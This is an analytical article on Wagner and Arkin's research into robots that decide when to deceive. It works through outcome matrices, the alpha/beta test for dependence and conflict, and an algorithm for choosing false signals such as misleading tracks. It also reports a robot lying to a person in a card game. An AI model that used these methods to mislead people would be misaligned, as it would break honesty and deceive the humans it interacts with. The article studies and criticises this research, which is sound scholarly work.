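# How a robot can decide when deception is appropriate

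## What it means for a robot to decide to deceive

Robot deception is the study of robots that mislead people or other machines. A designer can build a trick into a robot and fix in advance when the robot will use it. In a smaller body of work, the robot's control software makes that choice, using a stored description of the robot's situation to work out whether it calls for deception. The best-known attempt at such a program comes from Alan Wagner and Ronald Arkin, roboticists at the Georgia Institute of Technology.

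*Acting Deceptively*, a 2011 journal article by Wagner and Arkin, uses one running example. A valuable robot works at a military base that attackers are about to overrun. If they find the robot, they gain its hardware and the information it carries, so it has to hide. It can also try to influence where the attackers look, for instance by leaving muddy tracks that lead somewhere else. The robot is then the deceiver, and the soldier who searches for it is the mark.

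Before the robot lays those tracks, its software needs answers to four separate questions:

- Does the situation favour deception, in that the robot's fate depends on where the soldier looks and the two want opposite things?
- Would this particular soldier fall for it? Mud means nothing to a searcher who relies on a heat sensor.
- Is the deception worth its cost, including any trust the robot loses later?
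- Do the rules that govern the robot permit it?

Deciding to deceive involves separate questions about the situation, the signals the robot can send, the mark, the costs, and whether deception is permitted. Wagner and Arkin call their conditions on the situation necessary but not sufficient, since a robot in a situation that meets them may still have no false signal to send. Their program considers the situation and the mark. It accounts for costs only if someone has already included them in its starting numbers, and it has no step that checks for permission. Wagner and Arkin ask professional societies to discuss what regulations or guidelines should constrain designers. They also set aside robots for which the decision is made in advance, such as a machine for covert operations that deceives constantly, or the many machines that should never deceive.

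### Deception, lying, silence and error

Wagner and Arkin use a definition from biology, Bond and Robinson's description of deception as "a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator". Communication here includes words, signals, movements and even an insect's colour, and the deception need not be intentional. Wagner and Arkin read five steps into the definition: the deceiver selects a false communication and transmits it, the mark receives it and interprets it, and the interpretation influences what the mark does. In their example, a grasshopper's biology gives it colouring that resembles rock and moss, and a predator sees the colour, takes it for rock and moves on. The order of the steps matters, because tracks cannot help the robot if they appear after the soldier has chosen where to search. The mark's senses also matter, because colour camouflage does not work against a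 robot that sees in infrared.

Economists have instead started from the reasoning of the one being deceived. In *Towards a Theory of Deception*, Ettinger and Jehiel (2005) define deception as choosing actions to induce erroneous inferences and then taking advantage of them. They illustrate it with the Grimms' tale of the wolf and the seven young kids. The mother goat has taught the kids to recognise the wolf by his rough voice and black feet. The kids turn him away twice, and each time he learns what they are checking. On the third visit he has a soft voice and a white paw, and they open the door. Their rule is generally a good one, but they don't take into account that they have told the wolf what they check.

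The formal version of the argument uses eye contact. Suppose that a share *p* of people are not manipulative and like to look others in the eye. The rest slightly dislike it and do it only when they have something to gain, which happens in a share *s* of encounters. An observer who knows how often each kind of person makes eye contact overall, but does not separate the encounters where something is at stake from the others, will give a person who looks her in the eye the following probability of not being manipulative:

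*p* / (*p* + *s*(1 − *p*))

If *p* is one half and *s* is one fifth, this comes to about 83 per cent. The correct figure is 50 per cent, since everybody makes eye contact when something is at stake. The observer applies probability theory correctly but still reaches a false belief because her knowledge of other people is too coarse. The published version, *A Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2010), keeps the assumption of coarse knowledge and applies it to bargaining.

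The grasshopper deceives in Bond and Robinson's sense but not in the economists', because nobody chose its colour in order to cause an inference. Wagner and Arkin give this as their reason for preferring the biological definition. The definitions also differ on true statements. In Ettinger and Jehiel's (2021) *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, people played a game in which some senders of messages were malevolent and one period was the key one. Roughly a quarter of the time, malevolent senders told the truth until the key period and then lied. This tactic had a higher expected payoff than the other strategies observed, and most receivers who had not yet caught a lie were not cautious at the key period. Bond and Robinson's definition covers only the final lie, while a definition based on induced inferences can also cover the honest messages that prepared for it. The same would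 apply to a robot that builds a record of reliability in order to exploit it later.

In *Lies and Deception*, a later chapter on robots that speak falsely, Wagner adopts the common definition of a lie as a false statement whose maker knows it is false. Unlike deception, a lie therefore requires language and knowledge that the statement is false. Camouflage and false tracks are deceptions but not lies, while bluffs are both. A white lie, told to spare someone's feelings at no gain to the speaker, is a lie but not a deception in Bond and Robinson's sense. Their definition also excludes other-oriented deception, which is meant to benefit the mark.

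Wagner counts the half-truth as a deceptive lie and gives the example of a thief who truthfully denies stealing one item while hiding that he stole another. But the thief's statement is true, so it is not a lie by the definition given above. Polite lies raise a problem that matters more for the software. In Wagner's payoff tables, a polite lie benefits both speaker and listener, which would make it a deception under Bond and Robinson's wording. He avoids this by requiring that a deceptive lie also reduce the listener's payoff. Bond and Robinson's definition has no such requirement, yet Wagner and Arkin argue that deceiver and mark must be in conflict merely because the message is false. The polite lie is a counterexample, since it is false but benefits both.

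Silence can deceive only if it conveys something. A robot that sits behind a wall and leaves no tracks has sent no false message, although Wagner later listed the act of hiding among the earlier robot's deceptive behaviours. But if a robot that normally broadcasts its position stops doing so, a soldier may conclude that it has left the area. Its silence then misleads in much the same way as the grasshopper's colour.

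Error is harder to separate from deception, because false beliefs can arise without anyone intending them. In *Manipulation and Deception*, Cohen (2020) describes a man who tries to make a woman like him and, without meaning to, leaves her with false beliefs. Cohen treats such cases as manipulation and would narrow the scope of deception to exclude them. Bond and Robinson cannot draw the line at intent, since they admit unintentional deception, so their definition must rely on the words "tends to benefit" to exclude error. A robot with a faulty wheel that leaves a misleading track has made an error, even if the track happens to save it once. If a robot's program selects the track because it predicts that the soldier will follow it, the robot has something close to an intention, and its behaviour is the kind that Wagner and Arkin set out to produce.

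### Hide-and-seek as a table of outcomes

To reason about deception, a program needs a numerical description of the situation. Wagner and Arkin use an outcome matrix, a table that gives each of two agents' reward minus cost for every pair of actions they could choose. Formally, the matrix consists of a set of individuals, a set of actions for each individual, and a utility function for each individual that assigns a number to every combination of actions. The numbers have no unit, and zero means that nothing changes for that individual.

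The smallest useful case is hide-and-seek with two corridors. If the seeker finds the hider, the seeker gets +10 and the hider gets −10. If it doesn't, the payoffs are reversed. Wagner and Arkin picked the value 10 arbitrarily.

| | Hider goes left | Hider goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeker searches left** | seeker +10, hider −10 | seeker −10, hider +10 |
| **Seeker searches right** | seeker −10, hider +10 | seeker +10, hider −10 |

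A seeker who picks a corridor at random finds the hider half the time, so both sides average zero. If the hider chooses the left corridor, only the left column still applies, and the seeker would get +10 for searching left and −10 for searching right. These actual outcomes form the true matrix, which only the hider knows.

The hider wants the seeker to believe in a different table, the induced matrix, in which searching right brings +10 and searching left −10. It tries to create this belief by leaving tracks into the right-hand corridor. If the tracks work every time, the hider's average rises from zero to +10. In general, a deceiver can make the action it fears look worse than it is, make the action it hopes for look better, or do both.

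Wagner and Arkin have the robot build the table from a model of itself and a partner model. The partner model is the robot's stored description of the other agent, and consists of features for recognising it, the actions open to it, and its preferences over the results. Wagner and Arkin rely on an earlier method of Wagner's that improves partner models through repeated interaction and had worked only for partners whose characteristics stayed fixed.

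### What interdependence theory adds

Game theory uses the same tables to work out what each player should do, assuming that the players are rational. Wagner and Arkin combine it with interdependence theory, which Harold Kelley and John Thibaut set out in social psychology in 1978. Interdependence theory starts from the premise that people adjust their behaviour to the pattern of rewards and costs they perceive in a situation. It uses the tables to describe that pattern and how each person's choices affect the other.

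The theory places every situation between two people in a four-dimensional space, according to the pattern of numbers in its matrix. Wagner and Arkin's test uses two of the dimensions: interdependence (α), or how far an agent's outcome depends on what the other does, and correspondence (β), or how far the two agents' outcomes rise and fall together. Because only the numbers determine a situation's position, a prisoner's dilemma between bank robbers has the same position as one between soldiers in opposing trenches in the First World War. A rule stated in terms of these dimensions can therefore apply to situations that the robot's designer never listed, provided that the robot can fill in the matrix.

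The theory also explains why people facing the same payoffs act differently. In Wagner's account, a person perceives a given matrix, transforms it according to emotion and disposition, and acts on the resulting effective matrix. An egoist leaves the matrix unchanged, an altruist replaces their own outcomes with their partner's, and a cooperative person uses the sum of the two.

In the hide-and-seek table, an altruistic hider would score being found at +10 and have no reason to lay false tracks. A cooperative hider would score every outcome at zero and have no preference. Whether a robot prefers to deceive therefore depends on its disposition as well as on the situation. The deceiver in *Acting Deceptively* is an egoist because it always picks the action with the highest outcome for itself. Wagner gave robots other dispositions only in the later work on lying.

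### From evolved signals to a decision procedure

Robots had misled one another before anyone wrote a procedure for deciding to do so. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) ran artificial evolution on 100 colonies of ten simulated robots for 500 generations. Each colony searched an arena with a food source and a poison source. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range. The robots could also emit blue light, without penalty, which the others could see. A neural network with ten inputs wired directly to three outputs controlled each robot, and a 240-bit string encoded the strengths of the network's connections. These strings were random in the first generation, so the robots' initial responses to food, poison and signals were random too.

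The signaling that evolved depended on how closely the robots were related and on whether the experimenters bred from the best individuals or the best colonies. When each colony consisted of identical robots and the experimenters selected whole colonies, useful signals evolved in all 20 repetitions. The robots lit up mainly near food in 12 repetitions and mainly near poison in the other eight. When the robots were unrelated and the experimenters selected individuals, the robots tended to light up far from the food. In 17 of 20 repetitions the other robots were still attracted to blue light, and these colonies gathered less food than control colonies whose lights the experimenters had switched off.

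Floreano and colleagues offer a plausible account of how this arose. Early on, robots flashed at random, and more blue light came from around the food because more robots gathered there, so approaching blue light helped robots find food. At most eight of the ten robots could feed at once, so a robot that drew others away from the food reduced the competition for a place. Over the last 200 generations, the attraction to blue light weakened, as one would expect if following it was becoming less useful.

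These signals fit Bond and Robinson's definition because they were misleading and tended to benefit the sender. But no robot represented its rivals' beliefs or compared deceiving with not deceiving. Selection over generations had shaped the network to produce light under certain inputs. Such a robot could refrain from deceiving a partner whose interests matched its own only if it had also evolved to do so.

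Wagner and Arkin had the robot itself decide whether to deceive. They presented the test for whether a situation warrants deception at a 2009 IEEE symposium in Daejeon, South Korea. Their journal article, published online in September 2010 in the *International Journal of Social Robotics*, repeats that test and adds a method for choosing which false signal to send to a particular mark. The program looks for a false signal only if the test comes out positive. The article also reports hide-and-seek trials in simulation and on small wheeled robots. Georgia Tech's announcement that month, *Researchers Give Robots the Capability for Deceptive Behavior*, described the work as what is believed to be the first detailed examination of robot deception. The US Office of Naval Research funded the work, which fits the choice of a besieged base as the example, though the announcement also mentions rescue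 robots and notes that the content does not necessarily represent the Navy office's official view.

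## Testing the situation for dependence and conflict

Before Wagner and Arkin's program looks for a false signal, it checks whether the robot depends on the other agent and whether the two are in conflict. The inputs are the robot's model of itself and its partner model, and the output is a yes or a no. Wagner and Arkin set out the test as a short procedure:

1. Build an outcome matrix from the two models.
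2. Calculate the matrix's position in the four-dimensional space of interdependence theory.
3. Return yes if α is above one threshold and β is below another. Otherwise return no.

To build the matrix, the program pairs every action of the robot with every action of the mark and enters both agents' outcomes for each pair, so two corridors give four pairs and eight numbers. The result depends on the accuracy of those numbers. Wagner and Arkin (2008), in *Analyzing social situations for human–robot interaction*, describe the calculation in step two. They assume that the robot already has an accurate matrix, and note that the relation between outcomes often matters more than their exact size. That is true for a robot that only has to find its best action, but the deception test compares α and β with fixed thresholds, so exact sizes can change its result.

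Step two yields four numbers, but the test uses only α and β. One of the other two measures whether the agents affect each other through exchange, as in buying and selling, or through coordination, as when two rescuers lift a victim who is too heavy for one. The other measures whether one agent has more influence over the outcomes than its partner. Wagner and Arkin treat the thresholds for α and β as constants that depend on the application and give no method for setting them.

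### Why a useful lie needs dependence and conflict

Wagner and Arkin derive both conditions from two words in Bond and Robinson's definition of deception, "false" and "benefit".

The word "benefit" implies dependence, because a robot can benefit from deceiving someone only if its outcome depends on that person's actions. If its outcome is the same wherever the soldier goes, using false tracks to send him down another corridor doesn't help the robot.

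Wagner and Arkin argue that deception implies conflict because the deceiver's message is false. If the outcomes of deceiver and mark rose and fell together, a true message could be expected to benefit both, and the deceiver would have no use for a false one. In their example, tracks that lead to the robot's real hiding place are a true communication and help the soldier, while tracks that lead away from it help only the robot.

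The argument for dependence is sound, but it shows only that α must be above zero, while the test requires α to be above a threshold of about a half or two thirds. The argument for conflict is weaker because it assumes that an available true message would serve both agents as well as the false one. The polite lie discussed earlier is a counterexample, and so is a robot experiment described below.

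The published numbers also cast doubt on Wagner and Arkin's claim that the two conditions are necessary, but showing this requires the arithmetic.

### Computing α and β

In a game with two agents and two actions each, an agent's outcome can vary for three reasons: its own action, the other agent's action, and the way the two combine. Three numbers measure these effects:

- *R* is the agent's average outcome when it takes its first action, minus its average outcome when it takes its second.
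- *F* is the agent's average outcome when the other agent takes its first action, minus its average outcome when the other takes its second.
- *J* is the agent's average outcome when both take their first action or both take their second, minus its average outcome when one takes the first and the other the second.

Wagner and Arkin give the formulas for α and β in the 2008 paper and credit them to Kelley and Thibaut. They use other names for the three effects, but the expressions are the same. Each agent has its own α:

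α = (*F*² + *J*²) / (*R*² + *F*² + *J*²)

An agent's α is the share of the variation in its outcomes that does not come from its own action alone. It is 0 if the other agent's action makes no difference, and 1 if the agent's own action makes no difference when averaged over what the other might do. The deception test uses the deceiver's α.

The two agents share a single β, with subscripts to tell them apart:

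β = 2(*R*₁*F*₂ + *F*₁*R*₂ + *J*₁*J*₂) / (*R*₁² + *F*₁² + *J*₁² + *R*₂² + *F*₂² + *J*₂²)

The product *R*₁*F*₂ multiplies the effect of agent 1's action on agent 1 by its effect on agent 2. It is positive if the action helps both agents or harms both, and negative if it helps one and harms the other. *F*₁*R*₂ is the same product for agent 2's action, and *J*₁*J*₂ is the same product for the combination of the two actions. If both agents' outcomes vary by the same amount, β is their ordinary correlation coefficient.

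The prisoner's dilemma shows how this works. Wagner and Arkin use these outcomes:

| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Mark cooperates** | robot 8, mark 8 | robot 12, mark 0 |
| **Mark defects** | robot 0, mark 12 | robot 4, mark 4 |

Cooperation counts as the first action. The robot averages (8 + 0)/2 = 4 when it cooperates and (12 + 4)/2 = 8 when it defects, so *R* = 4 − 8 = −4. It averages (8 + 12)/2 = 10 when the mark cooperates and (0 + 4)/2 = 2 when the mark defects, so *F* = 10 − 2 = 8. When both choose the same action, the robot averages (8 + 4)/2 = 6, and when they choose different actions, it averages (12 + 0)/2 = 6, so *J* = 6 − 6 = 0. The game is symmetrical, so the mark has the same three values.

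α = (8² + 0²) / ((−4)² + 8² + 0²) = 64/80 = 0.8

β = 2((−4 × 8) + (8 × −4) + (0 × 0)) / (80 + 80) = −128/160 = −0.8

Most of the variation in the robot's outcome depends on what the mark does, and each agent gains from an action that makes the other lose twice as much. Both values match those Wagner and Arkin publish.

The formulas also reproduce the published values for the other four games. The table below lists each agent's four outcomes in this order: both agents take their first action; the agent takes its first and the other takes its second; the agent takes its second and the other takes its first; both take their second.

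| Game | Agent's outcomes | *R* | *F* | *J* | α | β | Does it warrant deception, according to Wagner and Arkin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 12, 6, 6, 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | No |
| Competitive | 6, 0, 12, 6 | −6 | 6 | 0 | 0.5 | −1.0 | Yes |
| Trust | 12, 0, 8, 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.2 | No |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 8, 0, 12, 4 | −4 | 8 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 | Yes |
| Chicken | 8, 4, 12, 0 | 0 | 8 | −4 | 1.0 | 0.2 | Yes/No |
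| Hide-and-seek (hider) | −10, 10, 10, −10 | 0 | 0 | −20 | 1.0 | −1.0 | Not among the five; the formulas give yes |

Hide-and-seek is at the corner of the space where dependence and conflict are both greatest. Neither corridor is better for the hider on average, and the hider's outcome depends entirely on whether the seeker picks the same one. The seeker's *J* is +20, so the two are in complete conflict.

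The formulas can also be checked against an example in the 2008 paper, a toxic spill with five hazards to clean up and two victims to rescue. An autonomous robot and a human-controlled robot each choose one of the two jobs, and in one version they achieve nothing unless both choose the same job. For this version, Wagner and Arkin report an α of 0.8 for the autonomous robot and a β of 0.7, and the formulas give 0.76 and 0.70. Their worked diagram mistakenly shows the human's *J* as 1.1 instead of the 2.25 their procedure gives, but their final β is consistent with 2.25.

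The deception test would return no for the spill, because the two sides largely want the same thing. A robot can still use α and β there. In 30 simulated trials of this version, a robot that used them to choose how far to consider its partner's outcomes helped rescue ten more victims than a robot that only maximised its own. It used a matrix that the experimenters had defined in advance.

### The threshold that changed

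Wagner and Arkin's 2009 version of the test requires a situation to have an α above 0.66 and a β below −0.33. The competitive game fails because its α is 0.5, but the table in the same paper lists it as warranting deception.

An author's copy of the 2011 article lowers the threshold for α to 0.49 and leaves the threshold for β unchanged. The competitive game now passes by 0.01, but the lower threshold makes one of Wagner and Arkin's explanations wrong. They say the cooperative game fails partly because its α is below 0.49, but they have just given its α as 0.5. The game still fails, because its β of 1.0 is far too high. The journal may have printed a different threshold, so anyone reusing the test should take the number from the journal's version.

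The discrepancy affects more than one example. In any two-action game of complete conflict where the combination of actions has no effect of its own (β is −1 and *J* is 0), each agent's gain is the other's loss, and the formulas imply that their two α values add up to 1. With a threshold of 0.66, the test can return yes for at most one of the two agents. With 0.49, it can return yes for both, but only if their values are almost equal. Wagner and Arkin describe competition as a setting in which deception is extremely common, so a threshold that always rules out deception for at least one side is hard to defend.

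Wagner and Arkin had set different boundaries in 2008 for another purpose. High interdependence began at an α of 0.75, and low correspondence meant a β of zero or less. They did not derive any of these numbers from data about when people or robots deceive. They seem to have chosen 0.49 so that the competitive game would give the intended result.

### What α and β leave out

The published numbers show a larger problem than the threshold. Wagner and Arkin do not report the following analysis of their numbers and formulas.

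The trust game and chicken have the same α, β and other two coordinates in Wagner and Arkin's table, so no rule based only on these four dimensions can separate them. Yet the trust game is marked "No" and chicken "Yes/No". The coordinates match even though *J* is 4 for both agents in the trust game and −4 for both in chicken, because the formulas use only the square of *J* and the product of the two agents' values, which are both 16 in either game.

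Wagner and Arkin explain the mixed result by saying that chicken warrants deception if the risky action is worth much more than the safe one. With the outcomes they print, chicken does not warrant deception, because its β of 0.2 is well above the threshold of −0.33. The outcome for taking the risk while the other agent plays safe would have to rise from 12 to about 135, with everything else unchanged, before β fell below the threshold. Smaller changes elsewhere in the table, such as a worse outcome for the agent that gives way, can also make chicken meet the test.

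The trust game and chicken differ in the respect that the test is supposed to detect. In the trust game, a robot that expects the mark to cooperate gets 12 by cooperating and 8 by not cooperating, so it has no reason to announce cooperation and then break its word. In chicken, each agent can play safe or take a risk, and if both take the risk they get the worst outcome, zero. Suppose the robot could back down but convinces the mark that it can't. The mark now expects 0 if it takes the risk and 4 if it plays safe, so it plays safe. The robot takes the risk and gets 12 instead of the 8 that each would get if both played safe, so its false message has benefited it at the mark's expense. Wagner and Arkin's example of chicken is negotiating a contract for a house, where a buyer might falsely claim to have no more money.

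The opposite problem arises in the prisoner's dilemma and the competitive game, which Wagner and Arkin say warrant deception. In both, the mark has a dominant action, one that is better for it whatever the robot does. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting brings the mark 12 instead of 8 if the robot cooperates, and 4 instead of 0 if the robot defects, so neither a false promise to cooperate nor a false threat to defect changes the mark's choice. In the competitive game, the mark's second action is always worth 6 more than its first, so a false message about the robot's move is again useless.

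A lie about the payoffs could still work. If the robot convinced the mark that anyone who defects faces a heavy penalty, the mark might cooperate, and the robot would gain. But a robot that can only misrepresent its position or its next move, for example by leaving muddy tracks, cannot tell this lie. In repeated play, a false promise may also affect what the mark expects to gain later, but the test uses a single payoff table and does not consider later rounds.

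Hide-and-seek has neither difficulty. The seeker has no dominant action, because its best corridor is the one where it thinks the robot is. A false belief about the robot's position is enough to change where the seeker looks, which benefits the robot. Hide-and-seek, Wagner and Arkin's running example, therefore suits their test better than the two games marked "yes" in their table.

A related test in *Recognizing Situations that Demand Trust* (Wagner and Arkin, 2011) comes closer to the missing distinction. It determines when one agent has to trust another by comparing individual cells of the matrix instead of summarising the matrix in α and β. For a situation to demand trust, the trusting agent must not act after the other agent. Its outcome must depend on the other agent if it trusts, but not much if it doesn't. It must do best if the other agent honours its trust, worse if it doesn't trust,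 and worst if the other agent betrays it.

They applied this test to the same five types of game, with two thresholds set arbitrarily at 6. The trust game and chicken passed, while the prisoner's dilemma, the competitive game and the cooperative game did not. The ranking of outcomes explains much of this pattern. If an agent prefers honoured trust to no trust, and no trust to betrayed trust, its best choice depends on what the other agent will do. A mark in that position has to guess the robot's move, so a false message about the move can affect its choice.

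A robot can't use the trust test unchanged to decide when to deceive. The test returns yes for the trust game, in which the robot gains nothing by lying, and it would return no for hide-and-seek, in which the seeker has no safe action. A test for deception would need to use the matrix to check whether a false belief would change the mark's best action and whether the robot would gain from that change.

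### Lies without conflict, and conflict that the test misses

One of Wagner's later experiments also contradicts the claim that a false message implies conflict. Wagner had a small humanoid robot look at a playing card while a person guessed its colour. The robot then announced whether the guess was right, and the person never saw the card. In the cooperative version of the game, the robot and the person each received 10 points if the person believed the guess was right and lost 10 otherwise. A false announcement was one of the actions in the matrix, and the program had no separate test for deception or concept of a lie.

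Over 20 rounds in which the robot cared only about its own points, it lied every time the person guessed wrong and never when the person guessed right. If the guess counts as the person's action, the formulas give this game an α of 1 and a β of +1. This β means the agents' interests agree perfectly, so the situational test would tell the robot not to deceive, even though lying is its best action whenever the person guesses wrong. Like polite lies, these lies count as deception under Bond and Robinson's definition but not under Wagner's narrower one.

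In the competitive version of the card game, the robot gained when the person believed the guess was wrong, so it lied after every correct guess and told the truth after every wrong one. This game has an α of 1 and a β of −1, the same values as hide-and-seek. The robot's behaviour agrees with the test, but the robot did not need the test to decide when to lie. It only had to compare the outcomes of a true and a false announcement.

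Wagner similarly places polite lies in cooperative situations, white lies in situations where the listener does not affect the speaker's outcome, and bluffs in competitive situations. Only bluffs occur in the kind of situation the situational test is meant to identify, so as a test for lying in general it would miss the other two types.

The test can also miss severe conflict, because β is sensitive to the scale of the numbers. In the standard hide-and-seek table, the seeker and hider each win or lose 10. Suppose the hider is a robot carrying secrets, so its outcomes are +100 and −100, while those of the soldier seeking it stay at +10 and −10. The two still want exactly opposite things, but β is now 2(−200 × 20) / (200² + 20²), or about −0.2, and the test returns no. This happens whenever one side's stakes are more than about six times the other's. A valuable robot at a besieged base could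 easily be in that position. Since outcomes have no unit, the designer has no obvious way to put a robot's losses and a soldier's gains on the same scale.

α measures a proportion, not an amount. Suppose that a robot's own choice changes its outcome by 100 on average and the mark's choice changes it by 20. Its α is about 0.04, so the test returns no, although a lie that influences the mark could be worth 20. Another robot might have almost nothing at stake, but if its outcome depends entirely on the mark, its α is 1. The test would let only the second robot continue, even though the first has more to gain from a lie.

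### A thousand random matrices

Wagner and Arkin also tested the procedure in a numerical simulation. They filled 1,000 two-by-two matrices with random numbers, and two simulated agents, a deceiver and a mark, each chose an action from every matrix. The actions were defined only by their numbers, and the simulation had no environment or movement.

The simulation had three conditions. In the first, neither agent deceived, and each chose the action that maximised its own outcome. In the second, the deceiver ran the situational test on every matrix. If the result was yes, the deceiver created an induced matrix. The mark then chose from the induced matrix while the deceiver chose from the true one. In the third, the mark chose from the induced matrix 80 per cent of the time and from the true one otherwise.

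Of the 1,000 matrices, 191 passed the test. The deceiver's average outcome was higher with perfect deception or 80 per cent success than with no deception (*p* < 0.01 for both). Wagner and Arkin point out that the whole difference came from these 191 situations, since the agents behaved identically in the other 809. They conclude that a robot that recognises when to deceive will obtain significantly better outcomes than one that doesn't.

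That conclusion goes further than the simulation supports. The rules of the simulation supplied the false belief, so the deceiver did not have to find a message that would create it. Wagner and Arkin acknowledge that they assumed the robot was capable of deception and had not yet justified the assumption. The simulation therefore shows what deception is worth at an assumed success rate, but provides no evidence that a robot could achieve 80 per cent or any other rate.

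It also doesn't show that the test picks out the right situations. To show that, Wagner and Arkin would have needed to compare their deceiver with one that deceived in 191 matrices picked at random, or in every matrix where a different choice by the mark would have helped it. If lies always succeed and carry no penalty, a robot that lies whenever it prefers the mark's other action can never do worse than one that lies only in situations that pass the test. A test for when to deceive becomes useful when lies can fail or carry a penalty, and only the 80 per cent condition included any risk of failure.

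The honest robot in the comparison may also have been a little weak as a control. In their 2008 simulations, Wagner and Arkin generated 1,000 random matrices with an α of at least 0.75 and a β of zero or less, which is close to the region where they later recommended deception. A robot that maximised its own outcome averaged 14.27, while a more cautious robot, which chose the action with the best guaranteed outcome, averaged 14.79. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the advantage may be small or absent. Still, the cautious strategy did best of the nine honest strategies they tried in that region, and the deception study did not use it as a control.

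The figure of 19.1 per cent appears with both thresholds for α, even though a threshold of 0.49 lets more matrices through than one of 0.66. If the random entries follow a normal distribution, the formulas imply that about 17 per cent of matrices pass with 0.66 and about 21 per cent with 0.49. Another distribution would change these figures somewhat, but the second would still be higher. The reported result lies halfway between the two estimates, so we can't tell from it which threshold the simulation used. The 2011 article reprints the chart of results with IEEE's 2009 copyright notice, which suggests that Wagner and Arkin reused the result without rerunning the simulation.

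The percentage describes random tables, not the situations that robots meet. Wagner and Arkin write that the robot at the military base would face thousands of situations, most of which would not warrant deception. The simulation can't support that estimate, because the pass rate depends on the thresholds and on how the program generates its numbers. Wagner and Arkin acknowledge that nobody has shown that the results hold for any existing robot, person or social situation.

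### The comparison with human judgement

Wagner and Arkin wanted the test's results to match people's judgments about when deception is appropriate. As evidence, they compare each of the five games to a familiar situation of the same type and consider whether people tend to deceive in it. They argue that teammates rarely deceive each other, that competitors often do, and that games such as poker rely on deception. They compare the trust game to lending a friend money. For the prisoner's dilemma, they cite military and police situations that the political scientist Robert Axelrod described.

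Wagner and Arkin chose the games, numbers, thresholds and everyday examples for this comparison, then judged for themselves, without participants, whether the results seemed right. They call the outcome preliminary evidence and say that "much more psychologically valid evidence will be required" to confirm the hypothesis strongly. They add that it would be hard, if not impossible, to show conclusively outside a psychological setting that the algorithm matches normal human deception. The simulation doesn't provide that evidence, they note, because it only measures the deceiver's outcomes.

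In their work on trust, Wagner and Arkin propose placing people in imaginary or virtual situations, asking them whether each one demands trust, and running the algorithm on the same situations. They were preparing to do this when they wrote. A similar experiment for deception would help. It could include chicken and the trust game, since the test gives identical results for both but lying benefits the deceiver in only one.

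## Predicting whether the other agent will be misled

If the situational test returns yes, this means only that the robot depends on the mark and is in conflict with it. The robot still needs a signal that this particular mark will notice, believe and act on. Wagner and Arkin's 2011 article adds an algorithm that looks for such a signal. The algorithm rests on their central claim that a deceiver needs specific knowledge of its mark, which they designed a simulated hide-and-seek experiment to explore.

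Camouflage seems to contradict the claim that a deceiver needs knowledge of the agent it deceives (the mark), because a grasshopper's colour hides it from birds even though it has no explicit information about them. One answer is that the grasshopper has implicit knowledge of the predator's senses. This makes the claim hard to refute, since one can credit any successful deceiver with implicit knowledge. The claim is easier to test on a robot, because an experimenter can control what information about the mark the program receives.

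### From the partner model to the induced matrix

The partner model stores the mark's features, available actions and preferences, but not its beliefs. The algorithm therefore has to represent a change in the mark's beliefs as a change in the mark's outcomes, even though a soldier who follows a false trail still wants what he wanted before.

After a positive result from the situational test, the algorithm works as follows:

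1. Find the mark's action that would give the robot its lowest outcome.
2. Subtract a constant from the mark's outcome for that action.
3. Add a constant to the mark's outcome for every other action. The result is the induced matrix.
4. For each false signal the robot could send, predict how the signal would change the partner model, and build the matrix that follows from the changed model.
5. Choose the signal whose predicted matrix comes closest to the induced matrix.
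6. Send the signal, then take the robot's best action according to the true matrix. The mark forms its own view of the situation and acts on it.

Wagner and Arkin call the two constants *k*₁ and *k*₂, the names they also give to the unrelated thresholds for α and β. The constants must be zero or more, and both were 20 in the experiments.

In the two-corridor game with the robot on the left, the mark gets +10 for searching left and −10 for searching right. Subtracting 20 from the first value and adding 20 to the second reverses the mark's preference, as would any two constants that add up to more than 20. Wagner and Arkin suggest that a robot might derive the constants from experience, its motivations or the true matrix. They also warn that large constants can produce an induced matrix that none of the robot's signals could create.

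With three corridors, 20 is already too large. If the robot hides on the left, the induced matrix gives the mark −10 for searching left and +10 for searching either of the other corridors. But a mark that knows there is only one robot can't expect to find it in both of the other corridors. If the mark assigns a probability *p* to a corridor, its expected outcome from searching there is 20*p* − 10. The three probabilities add up to 1, so the three expected outcomes add up to −10, while those in the induced matrix add up to +10. No signal can match the induced matrix exactly, so the robot's choice of signal depends on how the program measures closeness.

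Wagner and Arkin first used the Euclidean distance between the two matrices. This gave every entry the same weight, whether or not it affected the mark's choice. They then averaged the mark's outcomes for each action over all the robot's possible locations and compared those averages instead.

Their printed procedure is looser than their description of it. It accepts any signal whose matrix is "approximately equal" to the target, so a later signal can replace a better earlier one. If no signal is acceptable, the robot has nothing to send and no rule for giving up. Anyone who reuses the procedure would have to keep track of the best match and add such a rule.

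Outside hide-and-seek, the algorithm could also choose a poor signal, because it raises the value of all the mark's other actions by the same amount, including those that are nearly as bad for the robot as the worst one. If the robot would lose 100 when the mark searches the left corridor and 90 when it searches the centre, a signal that sends the mark to the centre could score as well as one that sends it to a harmless corridor. The program could avoid this, and do without the constants, by predicting the mark's action after each signal and choosing the signal that leads to the best outcome for the robot. The two methods should agree in hide-and-seek, because every wrong corridor is equally good for the hider.

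### How heat, sound and tracks change a belief

Step 4 requires predicting how information will affect the other agent's beliefs. Wagner and Arkin call this general problem challenging and open, and arguably the hardest part of deception between people. For hide-and-seek, they use a Bayesian network, a diagram that links causes to effects and gives the probability of each effect for each possible cause. The cause is the corridor the hider is in, and the effects are the locations of a heat signature, a sound and a set of tracks.

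The mark observes the effects and reasons back to the cause. For each corridor, the network multiplies four numbers:

P(corridor) × P(heat | corridor) × P(sound | corridor) × P(tracks | corridor)

It then scales the three results so that they add up to 1. In the published example, the heat, the sound and the tracks are all on the right. The mark's belief in the right corridor is 0.931, and its belief in each of the others is 0.0345.

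The article doesn't print the probabilities behind this result, but a simple set reproduces it. In this set, the three corridors are equally likely at the start, and each signal appears in the hider's real corridor with probability 0.6 and in each of the others with probability 0.2. With all three signals on the right, the right-hand corridor scores 0.6³ = 0.216 and the others score 0.2³ = 0.008 each, so the mark's belief in the right-hand corridor is 0.216 / 0.232 = 0.931. One signal on the right would produce a belief of 0.6, and two would produce 0.82. Heat on the right and tracks on the left would leave the mark undecided between those two corridors, at 0.43 each.

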